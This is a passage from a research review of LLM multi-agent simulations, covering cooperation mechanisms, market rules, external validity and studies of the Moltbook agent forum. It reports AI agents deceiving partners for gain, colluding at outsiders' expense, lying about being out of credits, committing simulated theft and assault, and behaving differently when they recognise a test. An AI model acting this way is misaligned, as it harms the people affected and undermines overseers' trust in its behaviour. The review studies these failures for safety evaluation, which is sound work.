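| Mechanism | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 to 0.14 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
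| Reputation, also the records of past partners | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.87 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.45 to 1.14 |

(A model can score above 1 because contracts move points between agents.)

Repetition, mediators and contracts raised the earnings of all six models. This is the best evidence so far for any protocol rule, especially as the experiment tested every pairing of models. In theory, all the mechanisms except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation equally well, so the differences in their results come from how the models used them. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly better. Reputation worked less well when models had more information about their partners. It also worked less well when another round was more likely, although that should have helped.

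Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. Average payoffs rose to about 1 under repetition, mediators and contracts, and fell to 0.02 without any mechanism. The gain came from replacing models that used the mechanisms badly, not from any model learning, so it depends on whether users would switch to the models that earn more.

Without a mechanism, five of the six models nearly always defected, including two that did not reason at length. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seen this mainly in reasoning models, but they did not tell their agents what to maximise. This difference in prompts may explain the different results, as may newer training.

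The mix of models can matter less in other games. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports on a public-goods game with a manager who can punish and reward. Groups that combined several models reached 99% to 100% cooperation whichever model the experimenters left out.

### The institution or the model

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) measures how much the rules matter when the agents and payoffs stay the same. The setting is a market, not a social dilemma. Four buyers value an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers can each supply one at a cost of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades, which create a total gain of (100 + 90 + 70) − (30 + 45 + 65) = 120.

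Five sets of rules determined who could propose a price, when, and to whom. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In the two posted markets, one side names prices and the other accepts or passes. In a double auction, agents arrive one at a time and accept a standing offer or make their own. In bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random. The table shows the percentage of the possible gain that each model's agents achieved over ten markets of five periods each.

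| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Sellers post prices | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Bargaining in pairs | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

In a standard decomposition of the variation among these 20 results, the rules account for about 32%, the model for 22% and their interaction for 46%, which includes some chance variation. The best rules therefore depend on the model, and vice versa. For example, Gemini did worst in the double auction and much better in bargaining, while Claude did the reverse.

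The call market did beat both posted markets and bargaining for every model, by between 9 and 41 points. Its program does the matching, which leaves less for the agents to get wrong. But Chupilkin changed timing, matching and the right to propose prices together, so the experiment can't show which matters most. The rules also determined who benefited most. Buyers got 84% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14% when buyers posted them.

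### How the rules compare

| Rule | Where it helped | Where it failed or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Visible contributions | Stopped a decline in contributions | Detailed records of partners reduced cooperation |
| Fixed cooperators | One or two in ten stopped or reversed a decline | Cooperation generally did not outlast them |
| Punishment | Simulations with formula-driven agents | Reduced contributions in four of nine models |
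| Messages | Less overfishing in GovSim | Nearly doubled a deceptive agent's earnings |
| Reputation | Raised average payoffs from 0.07 to 0.32 | Worked less well with more information |
| Unknown end date | The largest Qwen 2.5 model | No effect in smaller ones |
| Vote on a norm | Eight more rounds of survival on average | Little sign of a benefit for GPT-4o |
| Repetition | All six models | Several models still defected in the first round of some games |
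| Mediators and contracts | All six models | Weaker models used them badly |

None of these rules has met the full standard. Contracts and mediators come closest, since they worked across models and mixes of agents, but Tewolde and colleagues tested them only in groups of two or three and with one prompt format. Punishment fails the standard because its effect depends too much on the model. Messages fall short because their effect depends on the mix of agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, they helped honest pairs recover from accidental defections, and an agent could stop cooperating with a liar, but in the apple game nobody could exclude the liar from the harvest.

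Combining rules that each work alone is also risky, because a new rule can change how agents respond to the other rules. Similarly, changing a network's links seemed to change how readily agents copied errors.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

A rule that helps agents cooperate can harm people outside the group. In Chupilkin's market, buyers gain 59 and sellers gain 61 at a competitive price of 67. If the sellers agree to charge 89, only two trades take place, and the sellers gain 103 and the buyers 12. The total gain falls by only 5, but the buyers lose four fifths of theirs. The third seller loses its profit of 2, so the other two would have to compensate it, which an enforceable contract would make easy. Tewolde and colleagues name collusion as a risk of their own mechanisms.

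Rules can also encourage agents to make deals within a group. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, only Claude and Qwen agents offered private deals when the manager had no salary. When the manager had a salary, agents running on four more models also offered private deals.

The harm may fall on only some members. In the apple game with three benevolent agents and a deceptive one, messages raised the group's total earnings from 10.2 to 11.3 per round, but each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.1 to 1.4. Tirapongprasert and colleagues could see this only because they recorded each agent's payoff as well as the total.

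Rehm's agents could vote to expel a member, which left fewer agents to feed. In a controlled test, the same expulsion law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later. A group that expelled members still counted as a success if nobody starved. When the lake was too small for everyone, letting agents reason at length and giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start each raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these two changes, but all eleven successful groups with longer reasoning had expelled members, whereas ten of the eleven successful groups with a reserve kept all five.

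## Testing a simulation against real deployments

Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts and mediators only in short games with stated payoffs. A company whose agents buy and sell real goods would want to know whether the same rules would help its agents. This is a question of external validity, or how far a simulation's results hold in a real deployment.

### Stand-ins for people and samples of AI agents

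The households in the housing study represent people, whereas the agents in the clinical and travel-booking pipelines are samples of the AI agents that companies might deploy. A finding that counts against a simulation of people can still be useful to someone who deploys AI agents. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) mentions a social-media simulator called OASIS, whose agents copied early likes and dislikes more strongly than Reddit users do. A simulation of people that used those agents would exaggerate herding, but a company planning to deploy similar agents on a news feed would learn how its own agents might behave.

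Some common objections to these simulations therefore apply only when language models stand in for people. Language models tend to exaggerate the stereotypes of groups they imitate, and their training as helpful assistants may make them more alike than people are. Neither is a flaw when simulating AI agents, because the deployed agents will have the same tendencies. A simulation of AI agents can mislead if the simulated agent differs from the deployed one in its model version, prompt, tools, memory or the other agents it interacts with. For example, results from GPT-4o agents may not hold for a company whose agents run on another model.

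A simulation of customers bargaining with sales agents has both targets at once, and each side needs its own evidence.

### Four levels of validation

Researchers can check a simulation at four levels:

1. The code does what they intended. Liu and colleagues failed this check at first, when their program ignored some households' decisions to move.
2. Single agents respond as their real counterparts would in the same situation.
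3. The group produces the real pattern, such as the same average level of cooperation.
4. Interventions change the outcome as they would in reality.

A designer needs the fourth, because they have to choose between options. Suppose a new protocol cuts the failure rate from 30% to 20% in a simulation and from 12% to 2% in deployment. The simulated failure rates are both far too high, but the simulation correctly predicts that the protocol cuts failures by 10 percentage points. Another simulation might match the 12% exactly and still wrongly predict that the protocol raises the failure rate.

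This level is also the hardest to check, because someone has to run the intervention in the real system. Once they have, the designer no longer needs the simulation for that intervention, but comparing the two results indicates how far to trust the simulation about interventions that nobody has tried.

Most studies do far less than test a simulation against a real deployment. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers, found by March 2025, in which interacting LLM agents represented people. In 22 of them, the only main method of validation was subjective, such as asking whether the agents seemed believable, and 15 of those used no other validation at all. Fourteen papers used the judgement of experts, crowd-workers or language models, and in some cases a language model judged whether the LLM agents behaved realistically. Twelve relied mainly on comparisons with human data. None of the 35 carried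 out the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg considered necessary, and most ran the simulation only once.

Objective comparisons can also test the wrong thing. Researchers often build simulated platforms to study ranking algorithms, then check whether the posts read like real posts. Unless the algorithm responds to writing style, this check is weak evidence that the simulation reproduces the algorithm's effects, which depend more on when users react to each other and what they react to. Larooij and Törnberg call the relevant standard operational validity, meaning that a model is accurate enough for its intended purpose.

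The review covers an early period, and several later studies in this field used hundreds of runs. It also left out simulations of AI agents doing tasks, so its counts describe only the first target.

### The same average from different rules

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a match at the third level implies one at the second. They reran a large experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. In each round, each player chose whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 against a cooperator, who got nothing, and two defectors got nothing. Players then saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

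The researchers used both original networks, which were a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each and an uneven network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In a second condition, the program rewired the connections every round. The researchers called the two actions "green" and "brown" in the prompts to make the models less likely to recognise the game. Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation on the lattice, and the researchers continued with a version of Llama 4, whose results were closest to the human data. The table shows the average share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

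| Network | People | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven, fixed | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, rewired | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, rewired | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

In both populations, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the shape of the fixed network made little difference. The averages are within ten points of each other, which is a fair match, though choosing the best of nine models made a match on the lattice more likely.

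The individuals were less similar, with the LLM agents varying much less than people did in three of the four conditions. The exception was the uneven fixed network, where the LLM agents differed from people mainly by cooperating less. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report a distance of 0.091 between the two distributions there and take it as a sign of missing variety. But the two averages also differ by 0.091, and this measure of distance can never be smaller than the difference between the averages.

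The LLM agents also followed different rules from people. People's probability of cooperating rose linearly as more of their neighbours cooperated, with separate lines for players who had just cooperated and those who had just defected. On the fixed lattice, LLM agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated. For agents that had just cooperated, the probability of cooperating again differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random reduced this difference to 25 points.

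Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues warn that such a model may be "inadequate for causal explanation or intervention design", and their own averages support the warning. Rewiring the network, which is an intervention, lowered cooperation among people by 7.6 points on the lattice and 8.3 on the uneven network. Among LLM agents, it lowered cooperation by 5.3 points on the lattice but raised it by 4.7 on the uneven network. These figures seem to come from single runs, so the reversal needs replication. If it holds, the simulation predicted the wrong direction for the effect of rewiring the uneven network, even though it came within four points of the human average after the rewiring.

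### Checks on interventions

Comparing effects has a trap of its own when the human effect is small. Researchers often count a simulation as successful if its effect is close enough to the human one, within some margin δ. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, point out that a "simulation" that always predicts no effect passes the usual test whenever

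|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ,

where b is the measured human effect and SE is its standard error. If people's answers shift by 0.10 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.05, the left side is 0.18. With a margin of 0.20, always predicting zero would pass.

They applied this check to GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. GPT-4 passed 58, but predicting zero would also have passed 42 of those. Random predictions centred on zero, with as much noise as GPT-4's, would have passed about 61. GPT-4 did better than the random predictions on the comparisons where predicting zero failed, passing 16 when they would have passed only about 1.6.

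Shao and colleagues also simulated two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed three of four tests on people's intentions, but a prediction of zero effect would have passed all of them too. The experiments moved beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations among people and by 0.065 in the simulation.

Experiments on groups have fewer independent observations, so the human benchmark is less precise. In a group-discussion experiment that Shao and colleagues examined, the intervention raised the human score by 2.9 facts. The standard error was so large that even a perfect simulation would have needed a margin of at least 1.33 facts, nearly half the effect, to pass.

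In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) compared a simulated platform with a 2024 field experiment that added news to people's feeds, one of the few direct comparisons of this kind. They gave feeds of 40 real posts to 13,835 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Adding two news posts to each feed raised the share of actions that involved news from 1.1% to 7.6%, and adding four raised it to 12.0%. The effects in the two studies had the same direction and were similar in size relative to the amount of news added, although the field experiment measured watching and the simulation measured likes, comments, reposts and follows.

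However, the comparison with people did not cover the intervention that Li and colleagues found most promising, which was moving the same two added posts to the top of the feed. This produced about seven times as many news actions as leaving them in random positions. Pierucci and colleagues had found that LLM agents pick almost entirely from the top few positions, so the gain could be much smaller among people. A successful check on one intervention supports predictions about another only if both work through responses that the check has tested.

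A simulation can be useful in the field without passing the fourth level. *MAS4BE* (2026) describes a simulation of about 20,000 merchants whose outputs feed a ranking system. In a live controlled trial, adding these outputs improved the system's performance by 0.54 percentage points (p = 0.024). This shows that the simulation contains information about the merchants. The trial did not test the simulation's projections of what would happen under other business plans, which *MAS4BE* acknowledges "lack an external causal criterion".

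### Carrying an effect to another mix of agents

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, state the assumptions under which an experimental result would carry over to a new population. Researchers usually list ways in which external validity could fail instead, and Pearl and Bareinboim observe that such a list looks prudent, while stating assumptions invites criticism. An effect is transportable if researchers can work it out for the new population from an experiment elsewhere plus observations of the new population. They start with a causal graph and mark every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings. The method assumes that every unmarked variable works the same way in both.

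In the simplest case, the settings differ only in how common some trait z is, and the intervention does not change z. If P describes the simulation and P* the deployment, then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z),

where the sum runs over the values of z. The researcher takes the effect for each kind of agent from the simulation and the proportions from the deployment.

Suppose that telling agents to check their arithmetic before sending a message lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points for model A and 2 for model B. In a simulation where 80% of agents run on A, the average improvement is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. Reweighting for a deployment where 30% run on A gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points. Reweighting works here because an agent's arithmetic does not depend on its neighbours.

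Now suppose the new rule lets two trading agents sign a contract, which raises the success rate of their trades from 60% to 100%. Agents running on model A always sign, and those running on model B never do. If agents meet at random and a share *a* of them run on A, an A agent meets another with probability *a*, so its success rate rises by 40*a* percentage points on average. B agents gain nothing. In the simulation, *a* is 0.8, so A agents gain 32 points. In the deployment, *a* is 0.3. Reweighting the simulation's figure by that share gives an average gain across all agents of 0.3 × 32 = 9.6 points, but the true average is 0.3 × 40 × 0.3 = 3.6 points, because A agents also meet each other less often.

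The calculation is correct if z describes the pair. Two A agents gain 40 points, every other pair gains nothing, and 9% of pairs in the deployment consist of two A agents, which gives 3.6 again. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to whole networks. There, z includes an agent's own traits, its position in the network and the average traits of its neighbours. The method also requires overlap, meaning that every situation common in the deployment must have occurred in the experiment. A simulation made up entirely of A agents would provide no data on pairs that include a B.

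Du and colleagues tested their method on a field experiment about crop insurance in rural China, predicting the effects in each of three regions from data on the other two. The predictions were close in all three regions for the direct effect of an information session on the households that attended. The measured spillover from friends who attended fell inside the predicted interval in two regions, but both intervals were wide enough to include zero. In the third region, the method predicted that spillover would raise insurance take-up by 5.6 percentage points, and the measured effect was −0.7 points. The method therefore predicted the influence of agents on each other, which matters most in this field, less reliably than the direct effect.

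A good description of each agent's neighbours may not be enough if the agents interact for a long time, because a change in the mix of agents can push the group past a tipping point, after which every agent's neighbours behave differently. The researcher then has to simulate the new mix.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) provides a case with real models. In each of five simulated towns, ten agents lived together for up to 15 days. Four towns used a single model and the fifth used a mixture. Grok agents broke the rules against theft, arson and assault in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. Reweighting the published single-model rates by the number of actions each model's agents took in the mixed town would predict about 385 violations there, but the agents committed 237.

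Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop among Grok agents to their neighbours restraining them. That is plausible, but the Grok town died out within four days, so its rate covers a much shorter and more desperate period. The mixed town also had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles. Each published comparison uses one representative run, although repeated runs gave similar outcomes overall.

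### Obstacles in real deployments

Transporting a result from a simulation to a deployment requires knowing how the two differ, and developers often can't find out. A provider may update a model without changing its name, or retire the version that a study used. Companies keep their prompts private. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) argues that changing the wording of a prompt or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent. Even identical agents diverge if they have memory, because each carries its own history into the next task.

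When several companies own the agents, nobody sees the whole group. If a company owns 20% of the agents in a market and agents deal with each other in random pairs, its logs cover 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the dealings. Even in those dealings, it sees only its own agents' instructions. Logs may also omit the channel that matters, such as the shared cache in OpenAI's test environments.

Even with complete logs, a simulation can miss rare failures. If it runs 300 times without failing, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A deployment that handles 10,000 tasks a day could then have about 100 failures a day. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, with a larger factor for less trustworthy simulations. If the simulation never failed, the designer should apply the factor to the upper limit, because multiplying a rate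 of zero would still give zero. With a factor of five, the designer would plan for a failure rate of up to 5% after 300 runs without a failure. The choice of factor is a guess until someone has compared similar simulations with deployments. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately provoking rare and serious failures, for instance by adding a malfunctioning agent. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen.

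Agents may also recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified one of the climate experiments used by Shao and colleagues in all 20 calls. A model that stands in for people could then repeat the published result from memory, although Sonnet never reproduced that experiment's key figure on the main measure. A sample of deployed agents might instead behave better in an obvious test than they would at work. Changing the labels, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did, is a partial remedy. Comparing disguised and undisguised versions of the same scenario would show how much recognition affects behaviour.

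The most direct test would be to cause the failure in a live system, but this could harm customers who never agreed to take part. A company can instead introduce a new safeguard in randomly chosen groups of agents before the others, and compare how often failures occur naturally with and without it.

### Richer testbeds

Emergence World closes some of the gap between games and deployments. Its agents have more than 120 tools, several kinds of lasting memory, internet access, and live news and weather. They can propose laws and vote on them, and they die if they run out of energy. Short tests with a few fixed actions would miss much of what happened there. For example, the agents in the all-Claude town committed no thefts, arson or assaults, but the records contain 18 confirmed cases in which an agent lied about being out of credits to get more from the others.

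Akkil and colleagues did not compare their simulated world with any deployment, so it may not be representative, however detailed it is. The prompts forbid violence, but they also tell agents that they can regain influence by asserting "social dominance through physical interactions", with punching as an example. The role of resource strategist includes destabilising rivals, and in the mixed town the agent with that role committed 114 of the 237 violations. The agent whose role was to create conflict committed only three, so the roles do not determine behaviour by themselves. All five towns also used the same roles. Still, the violation rates are weak evidence of how agents that process invoices would behave. Researchers also can't repeat a run under the same conditions unless they switch off the live news.

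Emergence World would be more informative about deployments if its builders gave the agents a company's actual prompts and tools, then predicted the effect of a change the company was about to make.

### Staged rollouts

Reid and colleagues propose four stages of testing: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated sandbox, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. Each later stage tests the conclusions of the one before, and a discrepancy is a reason to stop and investigate. This is the most practical remedy for a company that controls all its agents, because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which differences between simulation and deployment matter.

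A pilot can still miss problems. Reid and colleagues note that the extra oversight may hide coordination problems that appear when people supervise less. A pilot can also be too small. In the earlier example of spreading errors, a pilot with three agents would look safe even though a group of ten would be unsafe. A company can reduce this risk by running pilots of several sizes and checking whether failures become more common as the groups grow.

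Random assignment would turn the rollout into a test at the fourth level, but the company would have to assign whole groups. If 1% of groups fail and a safeguard halves that rate, the company needs roughly 4,700 groups in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Staged rollouts can therefore test remedies for common failures, but few companies would have enough groups to test remedies for rare ones.

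### The 2026 funding call

No single owner can stage a rollout across a market that includes agents from many companies. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced grants of up to $1 million for research on such systems. (ARIA is a British government research agency.) The text of the call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, calls for "externally valid" testbeds, defined as "enabling a principled characterisation of the deployment conditions" under which people should and should not trust conclusions from a simulation.

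This is a better requirement than realism because meeting it means stating the limits of a result, as transportability also requires. A testbed with quite simple agents could meet it if its builders could show which deployments those agents resemble and which interventions have the same effects in those deployments as in the testbed. The call also invites methods that use data from real deployments to design and check testbeds.

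The published text doesn't specify what would meet the requirement, and it offers researchers no deployment data. A strict version would require applicants to register the predicted effects of several interventions, then compare them with the results of a live trial and with a prediction of no effect. A company would have to be willing to run the trial and share the results, including any failures by its agents.

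The call also suggests making large simulations affordable by using small models trained to imitate frontier ones. Each small model would be a surrogate, so researchers would have to check that it responds to interventions as the original does before testing whether the simulation matches a deployment.

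## What Moltbook showed about a live agent population

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum on which only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in late January 2026, and within days the press reported that agents there had founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity. The forum gave researchers millions of messages that LLM agents had exchanged outside any experiment. However, researchers didn't know which models or prompts most of the agents used, or how often a person had told them what to write.

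### How agents joined and who ran them

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an LLM agent running on its owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent joins when its owner installs Moltbook's instruction file, the agent registers, and the owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X. A timer then wakes the agent at intervals to download a checklist from Moltbook's server and work through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The interval was originally about four hours, but Moltbook changed it to 30 minutes on 5 February.

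About 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, according to the security firm Wiz. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only 184,909 of those agents had posted or commented by 6 October. Weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta bought the site in March. The site was still getting about 10,000 posts a day in October.

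### Telling owners from agents

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to work out which agents people were steering. The data covered the first fourteen days, with 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents. An agent left alone wakes on a schedule, so Li expected it to post at regular intervals, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any time. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

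CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap.

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0 for the gaps between its posts. Li labelled authors with a CoV below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1 human-influenced. Only 9,838 authors had the five posts needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% were labelled autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between.

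An agent that wakes on a regular schedule can still post irregularly. If it posts on a random tenth of its wakings, its CoV is about √(1 − 0.1) = 0.95, close to the human-influenced range without any human influence. Scripts that work in bursts have an even higher CoV. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the gaps between all actions, including comments, for the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of their study. They found irregular timing in 99 of them, although the typical gap was under four minutes. One account took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person to do by hand.

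Li also traced six themes that had made headlines. For each one, Li searched for keywords, found the first author to use them, and compared how common the theme was before and after a shutdown of the site.

| Theme | First author's timing | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
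| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed (CoV 0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Chance could explain why none of the themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, a finding Li stresses. Only 15.3% of classifiable authors had that label, so four authors picked at random would include none of them about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51). The falls after the shutdown don't identify human influence, because talk of "my human" fell more than three of the four themes Li attributes to people did, even though Li traces it to a phrase in Moltbook's own instruction file. Finding who first used a keyword also doesn't show why other agents took up the theme.

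### The shutdown as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange changes a condition for some participants and not others. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after Wiz found its database open to anyone, and reset every agent's access key before returning. Li uses the shutdown, which the paper puts at 44 hours, as the main validation of the timing measure. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-run agents returned first.

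The reset locked out both the agents that people were steering and those they weren't, because every agent needed a person to sign it in again. An early return therefore shows that an agent had an attentive owner, who may still have left it to write on its own. For the experiment to work, the reset would have had to lock out only one of the two kinds of agent.

The shutdown also distorts the measure that it is supposed to validate. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for two days before the shutdown and four days after it. It has 36 gaps of four hours and one of 44. The published method removes only gaps shorter than one second, so the 44-hour gap stays in and raises the CoV to 1.28, which would classify the agent as human-influenced. The same would happen to any agent that posted every four hours, had at least five posts and was active on both sides of the shutdown, however long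 it was active within the fourteen days. When Li used windows of a few days, 47.9% of authors counted as autonomous just after the restart and 39.3% in the following days, compared with 15.3% for the whole period. Li attributes the difference partly to irregularity that shows up only in a longer window, but the shutdown alone could produce much of it.

The shutdown dates are also a problem. Li writes that the site went down at 17:35 on 31 January and returned at 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. A 44-hour shutdown would have ended on 2 February. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, recorded 19,753 active accounts on 2 February and list none for the day before, so the site was probably back on 2 February. In that case, the "first six hours" began about a day after the actual restart. Li also writes in one passage that human-run agents came back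 first, and in another that autonomous agents did because they "required no manual reconfiguration".

Li also looked for support in the content of the posts, expecting human-influenced authors to show more signs such as promotional language or reports of finished tasks. The association between timing and content was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The result for the owners' profiles on X was also 0.04. Li reads these results as evidence that the signals capture independent aspects of human influence. That is possible, since an owner can schedule advertisements at regular times. But Li had introduced the other signals by saying they "should correlate with human influence", so a critic could fairly say that two attempts to confirm the timing measure failed.

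People did manipulate the site. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments that Li collected up to 5 February, and when two of them commented on the same post, the second typically followed within 12 seconds. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that activity peaked during American and European business hours. This suggests that people were prompting agents, although it could also mean that owners switched their computers off at night. Li's scepticism about the headlines is reasonable, but the 54.8% figure is not a usable estimate of the share of agents that people steered.

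### Changes to the agents' instructions

Moltbook's changes to its instructions offer better natural experiments because their dates and wording are on record. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six such changes in archived copies of the files and compared behaviour before and after each one. On 8 February, for example, the site limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. The limit didn't cover older agents, so they could have served as a comparison group to account for anything else that changed that week.

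Without a comparison group, the results are easy to misread. After Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion from its main community on 14 February, cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because total posts also fell by about 80%. Had the share stayed the same, cryptocurrency posts would still have dropped to about 4,700 a day. The ban can therefore account for only a few hundred of the nearly 20,000 daily posts that disappeared.

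Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents ignore general advice until it becomes a step in the checklist, but their evidence on voting is weak. When a redesign around 1 March told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell slightly. The same redesign told agents not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. This drop is stronger evidence that agents responded to the new instructions, though it covers only four days.

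### Interaction without influence

Li, Li and Zhou tested whether agents influence each other's posts. They collected 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February, and used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each comment, they measured how similar the agent's previous 20 posts and next 20 posts were to the post it had commented on. If reading and answering that post influenced the agent, its later posts should have been more similar to it than its earlier ones. On average they were not, and the results were similar for randomly chosen posts that the agent had not commented on.

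Votes also had no visible effect on what agents posted next. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent and checked whether its next ten were closer in meaning to the highest-scoring posts than to the lowest-scoring ones. The next ten were no closer to the high scorers than when the researchers shuffled the scores. In a small experiment, the researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed. The researchers call the overall pattern "interaction without influence".

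*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports the opposite on some points. It found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that hostile early replies made later replies in the same thread more hostile. The two studies measured different things, since an agent can post more often without changing its subject. The link between early and late hostility may also have a common cause, because a provocative post can draw hostile replies from early and late commenters who never read each other.

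### Like Reddit in some ways

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia compared the statistics of 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments on Moltbook with those of human platforms. As on Reddit, a few posts attracted very many comments and most attracted hardly any. The rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, as it does on Twitter. The clearest difference was in voting. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook the figure was only about six times (10^0.79).

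De Marzo, Marin and Garcia suggest that these regularities come from agents following majorities and preferring popular content. The site's feed could equally produce them. If the feed moves old posts down, posts will get fewer comments as they age, even if no agent pays attention to what the others like.

Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, just after Reddit had let users create their own communities. They grouped communities that shared more users than chance would predict, then measured how similar in meaning the posts were across each group. On Reddit, the average similarity was 0.61, against 0.34 when they shuffled the communities. On Moltbook, it was 0.43 against 0.35, so an agent's choice of communities had much less to do with what those communities were about.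 Moltbook's agents were also more likely to comment on several others without getting any reply. The comparison can't show whether these differences are due to the agents, their instructions or eighteen years of changes to the internet.

### Why influence looked so weak

In laboratory experiments, LLM agents often conform strongly. They settle on shared names in the naming game, and most models follow the majority when choosing between two meaningless letters. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) found that LLM agents copied each other more than people do, largely regardless of whether copying helped.

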